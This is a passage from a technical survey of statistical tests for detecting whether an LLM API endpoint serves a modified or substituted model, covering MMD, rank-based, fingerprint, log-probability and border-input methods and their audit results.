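Let $\pi(x)$ be the chance of drawing prompt $x$ from a stated set of prompts, $P(y\mid x)$ the baseline's probability of completing it with text $y$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the modified model's. For each model the evaluator draws a prompt, then a completion, and repeats this $N$ times. The hypothesis under test is that the joint distributions of prompts and completions are equal:

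$$\pi(x)P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

The test covers only the prompts in the set, because $\pi(x)$ is zero for any other prompt and the equation then holds whatever the models output.

With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a prompt has about $10^{255}$ possible 50-token completions. Nobody can estimate the probability of each one from a few hundred samples, so the evaluator has to compare some simpler property of the texts.

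### Maximum mean discrepancy

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, compares completions by how similar they are. If the models are the same, a completion from one should resemble a completion from the other as much as two completions from one model resemble each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the shortfall. For a similarity score, or kernel, $k$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_P')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q,y_Q')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_Q)$$

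where $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are independent completions from the baseline, and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are independent completions from the modified model. The evaluator compares only completions of the same prompt and averages over prompts.

The Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, worked best in their experiments. Suppose the baseline continues a prompt with "the red car" half the time and "the red bus" half the time, while the modified model writes "car" 10% of the time and "bus" 90%. Two baseline completions match at an average of 2.5 of the three positions, two completions from the modified model match at 2.82, and one completion from each model match at 2.5. The MMD is 2.5 + 2.82 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the models were identical.

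The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss a change in how tokens combine. Suppose the baseline answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while the modified model splits evenly between "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe". Each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is zero even though the meaning has reversed.

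An exact-match kernel, which scores 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise, would catch that reversal. With unlimited samples it can detect any difference, but long completions almost never match. Even if two completions from one model agreed at each position with a probability of 0.8, independently, they would agree at all 50 positions only about once in 70,000 pairs. Ten completions of each of 25 prompts give 1,125 pairs per model, so most samples would contain no identical pair. In the experiments on Llama-3 8B, exact matching detected a 4-bit copy 5% of the time and the Hamming kernel 93% of the time. Exact matching did better on programming problems, where it detected the 4-bit copy 77% of the time, presumably because short code solutions repeat more often than prose.

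### Turning the distance into a p-value

An MMD computed from samples is rarely zero, even when both samples come from the same model, so the evaluator needs a p-value. This is the chance of getting an MMD at least as large as the observed one if the model has not changed.

The evaluator can estimate the p-value by simulation, drawing both samples from the baseline, computing the MMD, and repeating this many times (1,000 in the main experiments). If 20 of the 1,000 simulated values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.02. This requires a large supply of baseline text. Gao and colleagues generated 15,000 completions per prompt.

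A permutation test needs no extra text. The evaluator pools the completions already collected, shuffles the labels that show which model wrote each one, and recomputes the MMD after every shuffle. If the models are the same, the labels are arbitrary and the real labeling should not stand out. A smaller check on two models found similar power for the two procedures. (Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists.)

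### What Model Equality Testing detected

The main experiments used 25 prompts. Each contained a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian and an instruction to continue the paragraph. The models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models from the Llama and Mistral families with 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and with copies that had a watermark, a statistical pattern added to make generated text traceable. They repeated the experiments with ten random sets of 25 prompts.

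With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 from each model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker against 16-bit (fp16) versions, where its power rose only slowly with more samples. Other kernels reached full power against these versions with enough samples, so the Hamming kernel is probably insensitive to the kind of difference that 16-bit rounding causes.

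The results also varied widely between models, which the median doesn't show. The test always detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B but detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. The choice of prompts had an equally large effect. For Llama-3 8B, power against the 8-bit copy was 11% with English excerpts alone and 100% with French or Spanish ones. An evaluator who used only English excerpts would probably have missed the change.

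Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and then tested it on the unrelated Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data, which took 42 training steps at a low learning rate, the test's power was already above 50%. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has been retrained may therefore not need prompts related to the training data, at least if the training updated all the weights. This result does not measure how much the model changed on code.

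These figures assume that the evaluator can see tokens. Commercial APIs often return only plain text, which is harder to compare character by character because the sequences are longer and become misaligned more easily. With ten completions per prompt, the power to detect the 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B fell from 93% to 38%. With 50 completions, it rose to 100%.

### The endpoint audit of summer 2024

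In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine companies serving Llama 3 and 3.1 models and flagged 11 of them. These were all four endpoints from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Another of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the audit, and the results are now historical. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 per endpoint.

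Because a provider could reasonably serve either full-precision or 16-bit weights, the audit flagged an endpoint only if its text differed from both. This protects honest providers but makes the test less likely to detect real changes. Under the final rule, the test never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B and flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time, so the small-model endpoints that passed could have been serving 8-bit copies.

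The size of the MMD was moderately predictive of how much accuracy had changed. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. It did not show whether accuracy had risen or fallen, and some endpoints that differed from the reference weights scored higher than the reference.

More recently, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tested relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They asked factual questions obscure enough that other models often answer differently, but not so obscure that the reference model's own answers vary. A wrong answer works too if the reference model gives it consistently, because the test is whether the relay gives the same answer. Of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms, 7 disagreed with the official version more often than the official version's own variation could explain,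 and 6 of those 7 were sold as Claude models.

### One answer per prompt: the rank-based uniformity test

Repeating a small set of prompts leaves less of the budget for new prompts, which usually add more information than repeats. It also produces a pattern that a dishonest provider could recognize, allowing it to send the test prompts to the real model and other users' prompts to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that avoids both problems by requesting a single answer to each prompt. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like normal traffic.

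The evaluator runs the baseline locally, generates 100 answers to each prompt for comparison, and then scores every answer. At each position, the baseline ranks all tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens the answer used. An answer made only of the baseline's top choices scores zero, and less probable tokens raise the score.

Next, the evaluator finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its percentile is 0.73. When the API serves the baseline, every percentile is equally likely, so the percentiles from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. Sort the $n$ percentiles as $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$, and let $e_i$ be the value that the $i$-th would have if they were perfectly evenly spaced.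 The statistic is

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_{(i)}-e_i\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{12n},\qquad e_i=\frac{i-0.5}{n}$$

Five evenly spaced percentiles (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) give the lowest possible test statistic, 0.017. Percentiles of 0.55, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.51, which is above the 5% threshold of about 0.44 for five prompts. This result would suggest that the API's answers are less likely under the baseline than the baseline's own answers.

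Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with MMD using 100 API answers for each. They averaged power over every share of requests going to the modified model, from none to all, so a useless test would score about 0.05. The rank test scored 0.39 on a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, and MMD scored 0.21. Both scored near 0.05 on the 8-bit copy of Gemma, and neither did well on the 8-bit copies of Llama and Mistral. The rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90 at detecting hidden system prompts designed to disable safety training.

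The rank test may have done better than MMD partly because it used 100 prompts once each, while MMD used 10 prompts ten times each. Ranking within each prompt also matters. A third test, which pooled the same scores from the same 100 prompts before comparing the models, scored only 0.02 on the 4-bit Gemma. Some prompts lead to more surprising answers than others, and pooling probably lets those differences hide the effect of compression.

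The rank test also tolerates small formatting differences. One provider's version of Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer. That shifted every later character by one place, so the character-level Hamming test rejected the endpoint every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the Hamming test rejected the endpoint in 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%.

This test requires a working copy of the baseline. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that the API under test does not have to return log probabilities, but the local model has to score every answer. Outsiders can therefore run the test only on open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer could run it if it had kept the old version, while a customer would have to fall back on comparing text from two endpoints or two dates. Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knows the method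 and tries to defeat it. If the concern is an accidental fault rather than cheating, the evaluator does not need to disguise the test, though ordinary prompts are still closer to the traffic that users care about.

### Five multiple-choice prompts: distributional fingerprint auditing

Limiting the possible answers removes the problem of long outputs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes distributional fingerprint auditing, in which each prompt requires a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models have stable and distinctive preferences even when the choice should be random. The method uses five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, and collects 50 replies to each from the suspect endpoint. It compares these with a stored fingerprint of 1,000 replies per prompt from a trusted endpoint, so the evaluator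 needs no weights or probabilities from either model. Replies that break the required format form a separate category.

A chi-squared test compares the counts for each prompt. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and 50 replies from each model. The baseline chose A 25 times and the modified model 39 times. Together they chose A in 64% of replies, so if they have the same preferences, each should have chosen A about 32 times and B about 18 times. The statistic adds up the squared differences from those expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

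$$\chi^2=\frac{(25-32)^2}{32}+\frac{(25-18)^2}{18}+\frac{(39-32)^2}{32}+\frac{(11-18)^2}{18}\approx 8.5$$

With two options, this corresponds to a p-value of 0.0035.

Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 current models for each of the others and ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 ordered pairs. For most pairs, the average p-value after combining the five prompts was between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest pair, Tencent's Hy3 substituted for GLM-5.3, had an average of about 0.005. For each of four claimed models, the share of correct decisions, including passing the genuine model, was above 99.5% at 50 replies per prompt. At ten replies, it was still about 98% for DeepSeek Flash but fell to 91.5% for GLM-5.3.

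One audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model, and collecting the fingerprint cost between $0.06 and $0.96. (Methods that need just one output token are the natural comparison, and the next section covers them.)

Replacing one model with another is a much larger change than compressing a model or training it for a few more steps, so the 240 pairs do not show how well the method detects small drift. The five requests to pick a letter or a color also cannot measure drift on a service's real traffic, because they are not a sample of it.

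### Averaging the evidence or letting the strongest prompts dominate

Five prompts give five p-values, and the evaluator needs one decision. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, developed for genetics, where a few DNA variants among thousands may be linked to a disease. For $J$ p-values,

$$T=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p_{\text{combined}}=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

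(Here π is the ordinary constant.) The transformation turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0, 0.05 into 6.3 and 0.001 into 318, so the smallest p-values dominate the sum. Model Equality Testing instead takes a plain average over all prompts.

The example below extends the two-option prompt above to five prompts. The model's output distribution has changed only for the first prompt, and the small differences in the others are due to chance.

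| Prompt | Baseline chose A | Modified chose A | χ² | p-value | Transformed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 8.51 | 0.0035 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 30 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 0.37 | 0.54 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 15 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.83 | −1.7 |
| Average | | | 2.04 | | 17.7 |

An unchanged model has an average χ² of about 1 here. An average of 2.04 over five prompts has a p-value of 0.070, so a test at the 5% level would miss the change. Combining the five prompts' p-values with the Cauchy method gives 0.018, which is low enough to detect it. The result is almost the same as multiplying the smallest p-value by five to allow for five tests.

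The result reverses if every prompt has changed a little. Suppose each of the five prompts has a χ² of 3, which gives a p-value of 0.083. Their average has a p-value of 0.010, but the Cauchy combination is still 0.083, because combining equal p-values this way returns the same value. Averaging is therefore better for detecting changes that affect most prompts slightly, as compression often does, while the Cauchy combination is better for changes confined to a few prompts. The Cauchy combination also helps if a provider recognizes some of the prompts and answers those with the genuine model.

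Liu and Xie developed the method mainly because related tests are rarely independent. According to *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), the combined p-value is exact if the separate ones are independent or rise and fall together perfectly. Liu and Xie proved that small combined p-values are also approximately right between these two extremes, provided that each pair of underlying test statistics follows a joint normal distribution. In *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, Long, Li and colleagues (2021) relaxed that condition. They also showed that the method is at least as powerful as using the smallest p-value alone when the number of p-values grows without limit, a result that may not apply to only five prompts.

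Miao and colleagues raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, so a single prompt can't lower the combined p-value much below about 0.0005. If both models give identical counts on a prompt, its p-value is 1 and its transformed value is minus infinity, which would cancel the evidence of a change from all the other prompts. An evaluator should therefore also cap p-values slightly below 1.

The Cauchy combination does not measure how much the model has drifted. A combined p-value dominated by one prompt shows only that the outputs differ on at least one prompt, whereas an average MMD over randomly drawn prompts estimates a distance for the whole set they came from. The evaluator should also report each prompt's p-value, since the difference on the dominant prompt may have a trivial cause, such as a new answer format.

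### Rejections caused by settings alone

All of these tests compare the text a service returns, which depends on its settings as well as its weights. Miao and colleagues tried 26 configuration changes on four models without changing the models themselves, although not every change was available for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, but some small changes made the other three models fail often. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits after any of the moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the large changes, such as a new persona.

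Long completions are also sensitive to settings. Fang and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing on five unchanged models under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added reference documents, and the test wrongly reported a change in 29 of 30 trials. Their own test, which uses factual questions, reported no changes in the same trials and detected all 60 model substitutions.

Such rejections are false alarms for a customer who wants to know if a reseller has swapped the model. But someone checking whether an old safety evaluation still applies should count a new system prompt as a modification, since a test that ignores it could miss the change that matters. Before collecting any text, the evaluator should decide which settings may vary.

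Allowing for more settings makes a test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* set thresholds so that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would each pass at least 95% of the time, then sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model. At these thresholds, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected the substitution. *API-TAIL*'s own method fits a single temperature to the whole batch of answers, which accounts for most differences in settings, and then counts the answers that are still very improbable under the advertised model. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and falsely flagged each of 26 endpoints serving the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time.

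That method is designed to find individual answers from another model, and is weaker when that model is similar. It almost never detected one deployment of the previous Qwen release on long answers, even when a quarter of the requests went to it. Endpoints serving 4-bit weights also passed on short answers. A slightly fine-tuned or compressed copy, which shifts every answer a little, could also pass.

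## Choosing a few prompts that react to very small changes

The tests in the previous section often missed small changes because random variation in long answers hid them. An evaluator who only needs to know whether anything has changed can avoid much of that variation by choosing different prompts. Identical models have the same output distribution on every prompt, so a reliable difference on even one prompt shows that the models differ.

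### Purposive sampling

Purposive sampling means choosing units for what they are likely to reveal instead of drawing them at random. Hand-picked samples can give biased averages, which is why Neyman objected to them, but a test for any change does not estimate an average. The choice of prompts affects how often the test detects a change, but it does not raise the false-alarm rate if the evaluator picks the prompts using only the baseline's behavior and then collects new responses for the test.

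Random samples are inefficient because most prompts give the same result before and after an update. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that 78.7% of benchmark items showed no reliable change between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 72.0% showed none between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. On most of these items, both versions were always right or always wrong. Among the items that did change reliably, the median shift in accuracy was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen. An evaluator who knew in advance which items would react could have detected either update with a handful of them.

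Choosing inputs that react to small changes in a model predates large language models. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) slightly alters ordinary inputs to make a neural network's outputs very sensitive to its weights. It detected tampering more than 99% of the time with fewer than ten queries. *TamperNN* (2019) describes a simpler search that adds a small random amount to every weight of a classifier and keeps the inputs whose predicted label changes. Both methods need the original model's weights, which customers of a closed language model don't have.

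### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

If an API returns log probabilities, one output token can be enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" several times to each version and record the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's, so the method compares averages. Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ be the mean log probabilities of token $i$ in the two sets of responses, and let $m$ be the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists. The test statistic is

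$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest log probability on that list. A permutation test on the pooled responses then turns $S$ into a p-value.

Log probabilities carry far more information than sampled tokens. Suppose a modification lowers one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.49. An evaluator using only sampled tokens would need about 39,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same change lowers the token's log probability by 0.020. If the log probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 between identical requests, ten responses from each version measure the fall with a standard error of 0.0045.

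### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 variants of a model through ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning (which trains a small set of added weights), pruning and random noise in the weights. Each kind of change ranges from tiny to severe. Fine-tuning, for example, runs from 1 to 512 steps, with one real conversation per step. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants, and ran 1,000 tests on each variant and 1,000 null tests on each original.

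The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the results. It is the chance that a test on a changed model gives a larger statistic than a test of the original against itself. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on MMLU algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
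| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a lot, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. The costs are for one response to each prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test in the benchmark used ten responses per prompt from each version, so running a complete test every hour would cost much more with any of the three methods.

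The overall AUC depends on the mix of easy and hard variants. On pruning, log probability tracking kept an AUC of 0.9 when only about 0.1% of the weights were removed, the smallest amount tested. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights removed, and Model Equality Testing needed half. LoRA changes were hard for every method to detect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, so the number of training steps alone is a poor guide to how easy a change is to detect.

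The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts, the longest (33 tokens) had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest. Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning change weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt, and log probabilities are precise enough to show these shifts.

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule for the live monitoring of 189 endpoints. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the next, and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, are therefore large, and the monitoring would have missed many of the small modifications that the method detected in TinyChange.

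A one-token test cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Border inputs and the effect of low temperature

Most endpoints return only text, so the choice of prompt matters a great deal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit at the first output position. Sampling from these prompts at a low temperature makes even a tiny change in the logits visible. Suppose a modification raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, the tokens' probabilities move from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, a change too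 small to notice. At temperature 0.01, they move to 73% and 27%, and at 0.001 the first token is practically certain.

Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. Let $h$ be the direction in which a modification moves the weights, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that shows how fast each logit responds to each weight. If $p$ is the vector of token probabilities at temperature $T$, then

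$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma(p)\,J\,h,\qquad \Sigma(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

The product $u=Jh$ lists how fast each logit changes, and the expression is the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, divided by $T^2$. With only two possible tokens, of probability $p_1$ and $1-p_1$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p_1(1-p_1)\,(u_1-u_2)^2}{T^2}$$

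Dividing by $T^2$ magnifies the signal at low temperatures, but lowering the temperature also concentrates probability on the top token, which shrinks $p_1(1-p_1)$. If one token has the highest logit by a margin $g$, this product falls roughly as $e^{-g/T}$, much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio $p_1(1-p_1)/T^2$ goes to zero. If two tokens are tied, the product stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit. The theorem proves this for any vocabulary size and any number of tied tokens. The only exceptions are modifications that move all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, and a random change to the weights has zero probability of doing that.

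The ratio determines how many responses the evaluator needs. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$ and $n$ responses, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with probability of about $\Phi(1.645-\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\mathrm{SNR})$. The table uses this to find the number of responses that gives an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 shift in the logit difference, when the evaluator already knows the baseline's probabilities:

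| Temperature | Two tied tokens | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 247,000 | about 315,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,500 | about 14 million |
| 0.01 | about 25 | more than 10⁴⁴ |

A border input is hardly better than any other prompt at temperature 1, so the benefit comes from combining a tie with a low temperature.

If logits could take any value, exact ties would practically never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and to small variations between runs on the same model. Chauvin also reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls toward zero, but that for many providers the number at exactly zero differs from this limit. The difference is unexplained, and it leaves a gap between theory and practice because the theorem describes the limit, while the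 method normally uses temperature 0.

### Finding border inputs

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) starts with a list of one-token prompts. It sends each prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps it as a border input if the first output token is not the same all three times. It then sends each border input another 50 times to record which tokens the baseline produces and how often.

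Under a simple model, the best limit is three requests per candidate. Two equally likely tokens both appear within two responses half the time, within three 75% of the time and within four 87.5% of the time. But most candidates are not border inputs, and extra requests on those are wasted. If $f$ is the share of candidates with a two-way tie, finding one takes an average of $4/f$ requests with a limit of two per candidate and $4/f-2/3$ with a limit of three. When $f$ is 2%, that is 200 requests for a limit of two, 199 for three and 227 for four. Four is the best limit only if more than 75% of candidates are border inputs. A limit of three needs only slightly fewer requests than a limit of two, but it also finds 50% more border inputs from the same list, which helps if the list is short.

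Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints that reason before answering, using the first token of the reasoning. They found five or more border inputs on 66–69%. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so outside users couldn't see its first token. All 131 endpoints were low-priced, at an average of no more than $0.50 per million tokens, so these shares may not hold for the most expensive models.

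### The support test and its error rates

In theory, at a temperature close to zero, a border input produces each of its tied tokens equally often and no others. The set of possible tokens is called the support. The simplest test compares the tokens in the 50 reference responses with those in a few new ones and reports a change if any token appears in only one set.

Suppose the baseline has two tied tokens and the modification breaks the tie, so that only one of them still appears. The 50 reference responses almost certainly contain both tokens, and the new responses lack one, so the test detects the change every time. False alarms are the problem. An unchanged model may happen to give the same token in all $n$ new responses, with probability

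$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

The support test compares the set of tokens a model returns for a prompt with a reference set. On a border input, where two tokens are tied as the most likely, an unchanged model can cause a false alarm by returning the same token every time. This happens 25% of the time with three responses and 0.8% of the time with eight. If a difference on any of five border inputs triggers the alarm, the false-alarm rate is 76% with three responses per prompt and 4% with eight. Chauvin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the sum of any test's false-alarm and miss rates, and for two tied tokens the support test comes within a factor of four of it.

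False alarms are more common when more tokens are tied. If three are tied, an unchanged model fails to produce all three in three responses 78% of the time, and the evaluator needs 15 responses to bring this below 1%. Uneven probabilities also make false alarms more common. A prompt can pass the search because small hardware variations occasionally reverse a near-tie. If the second token appears in only 10% of responses, three new responses from an unchanged model will all be the same 73% of the time.

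### Averaging over several prompts

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the strict test with an average over five prompts. They computed the total variation distance between the reference responses and the new ones for each border input, then compared the average distance with a threshold. With this test, one prompt that happens to give three identical responses raises the average but doesn't cause an alarm by itself.

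With a reference split of 50–50, three new responses can be divided 2–1, a distance of 0.167, or be identical, a distance of 0.5. The table shows what follows for five prompts, first for an unchanged model and then for a modified one in which three of the five ties have broken:

| Prompts with three identical responses | Average distance | Unchanged model | Three ties broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 23.7% | 0 |
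| 1 | 0.233 | 39.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 26.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 8.8% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 0.433 | 1.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.1% | 6.3% |

A threshold of 0.4 gives false alarms 1.6% of the time and detects this modification 44% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 detects the modification every time but raises the false-alarm rate to 10.4%. If all five ties had broken, the average distance would be at least 0.5 and either threshold would detect the change. The evaluator can set the threshold from repeated tests of the unchanged baseline instead of assuming even ties.

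With a fixed number of requests, it also helps to use several prompts. Sampling five border inputs ten times each outperformed sampling one border input 50 times, probably because a small modification can leave a particular tie almost intact. This can happen if both logits move together or rounding hides the difference, and more responses to that prompt then add very little. If a modification breaks each tie independently with a probability of 70%, a single border input can reveal it at most 70% of the time, however often the evaluator samples it. With five border inputs, at least one tie breaks 99.8% of the time, and ten responses per prompt are enough to detect the break. With that many responses, the strict test would have a false-alarm rate of about 1% across all five prompts.

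### How well border inputs detect changes

For the main tests, Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts and three new responses to each. On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year with hourly checks. The next best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step. An AUC of 0.9 leaves some overlap between changed and unchanged models, which matters more with hourly checks because they have thousands of chances to give a false alarm.

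They also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days, collecting three responses to each border input daily. These endpoints came from an earlier set of 93, not from the 131 in the search above. They counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Breaking all five ties would by itself put the average close to 0.5, so this rule is more likely to detect larger changes, such as those that introduce new tokens.

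Eight endpoints met the rule. One was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which the company redirected on January 29, 2026 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Together AI's *Deprecations* page confirms the redirect and describes the new model as an upgraded version from the same lineage. Two others, at different providers, served DeepSeek-V3-0324, and their changes may reflect a move to DeepSeek-V3.1 like the one Together AI had announced that month. The changes at the other five have no public explanation.

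### What sensitive prompts cannot measure

A large difference at a border input does not mean that the model has changed much in ordinary use. For example, two modifications might shift logit differences with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.2. Either can break an exact tie, and at a temperature near zero the total variation distance at that prompt is then 0.5 in both cases. But on ordinary text where the density of margins near zero is 0.2, the approximation from Section 3 gives disagreement rates of 0.016% and 1.6% respectively.

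Weighting cannot correct this, because a customer's question about a tax form has no chance of being selected if the evaluator sends only the letter "x" or a few tied prompts. Auditing standards similarly distinguish sampling from more limited checks. PCAOB's *AU350 39*, an earlier version of a US standard, requires that every item in a population have an opportunity to be selected, so that the sample can be expected to represent the population. Under PCAOB's *AU Section 9350*, a check might not count as audit sampling if it provides only limited knowledge and is not meant to evaluate a characteristic of the whole balance.

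Sensitive prompts also react to changes that users would never notice. In one of the 37 cases that log probability tracking flagged, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 alarm that the provider Parasail traced to a switch of hardware supplier after a machine failed. Chauvin argues that providers should disclose even small changes so that customers can check their own uses. An evaluator can respond to an alarm by running a fuller comparison on a random sample, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for log probability tracking.

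Border inputs also transfer poorly from one endpoint to another. Chauvin and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a prompt is a border input on a second endpoint if it is one on the first, divided by the odds if it is not. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. The ratio was 1.07 for different models and 2.40 for the same model at different providers. Even 2.40 is a weak relationship, because if 2% of other prompts are border inputs on the second endpoint, only about 4.7% of the first endpoint's border inputs are also border inputs on the second. In the earlier set of 93 endpoints, the search found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API in 4,720 requests, and none on Amazon Bedrock in 14,980.

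Prompts for identifying a model should instead produce the same answers when only the provider changes. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks for one-word answers to everyday requests, such as a random number or a color, and samples them at temperature 1. With about 120 requests, the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were equal at 10.6%. The method helps a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a different model, but it is not designed to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

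Leshin and colleagues use one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, so they don't have to search for new prompts after each change. In their tests, this set detected an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B at the first check after the switch, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each check takes 800 short requests, while checking five border inputs takes 15. However, the evaluator has to find the border inputs and record their reference responses while the provider is still serving the baseline.

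## Measuring ordinary variation and monitoring repeatedly

Tests that detect tiny changes can also detect ordinary variation in an unchanged model. Before calling a difference drift, an evaluator needs to know how much the baseline model's results vary across repeated runs.

### Why an unchanged model differs from itself

The most obvious cause is random sampling. Greedy decoding and teacher forcing both avoid it, but small numerical differences in the logits remain.

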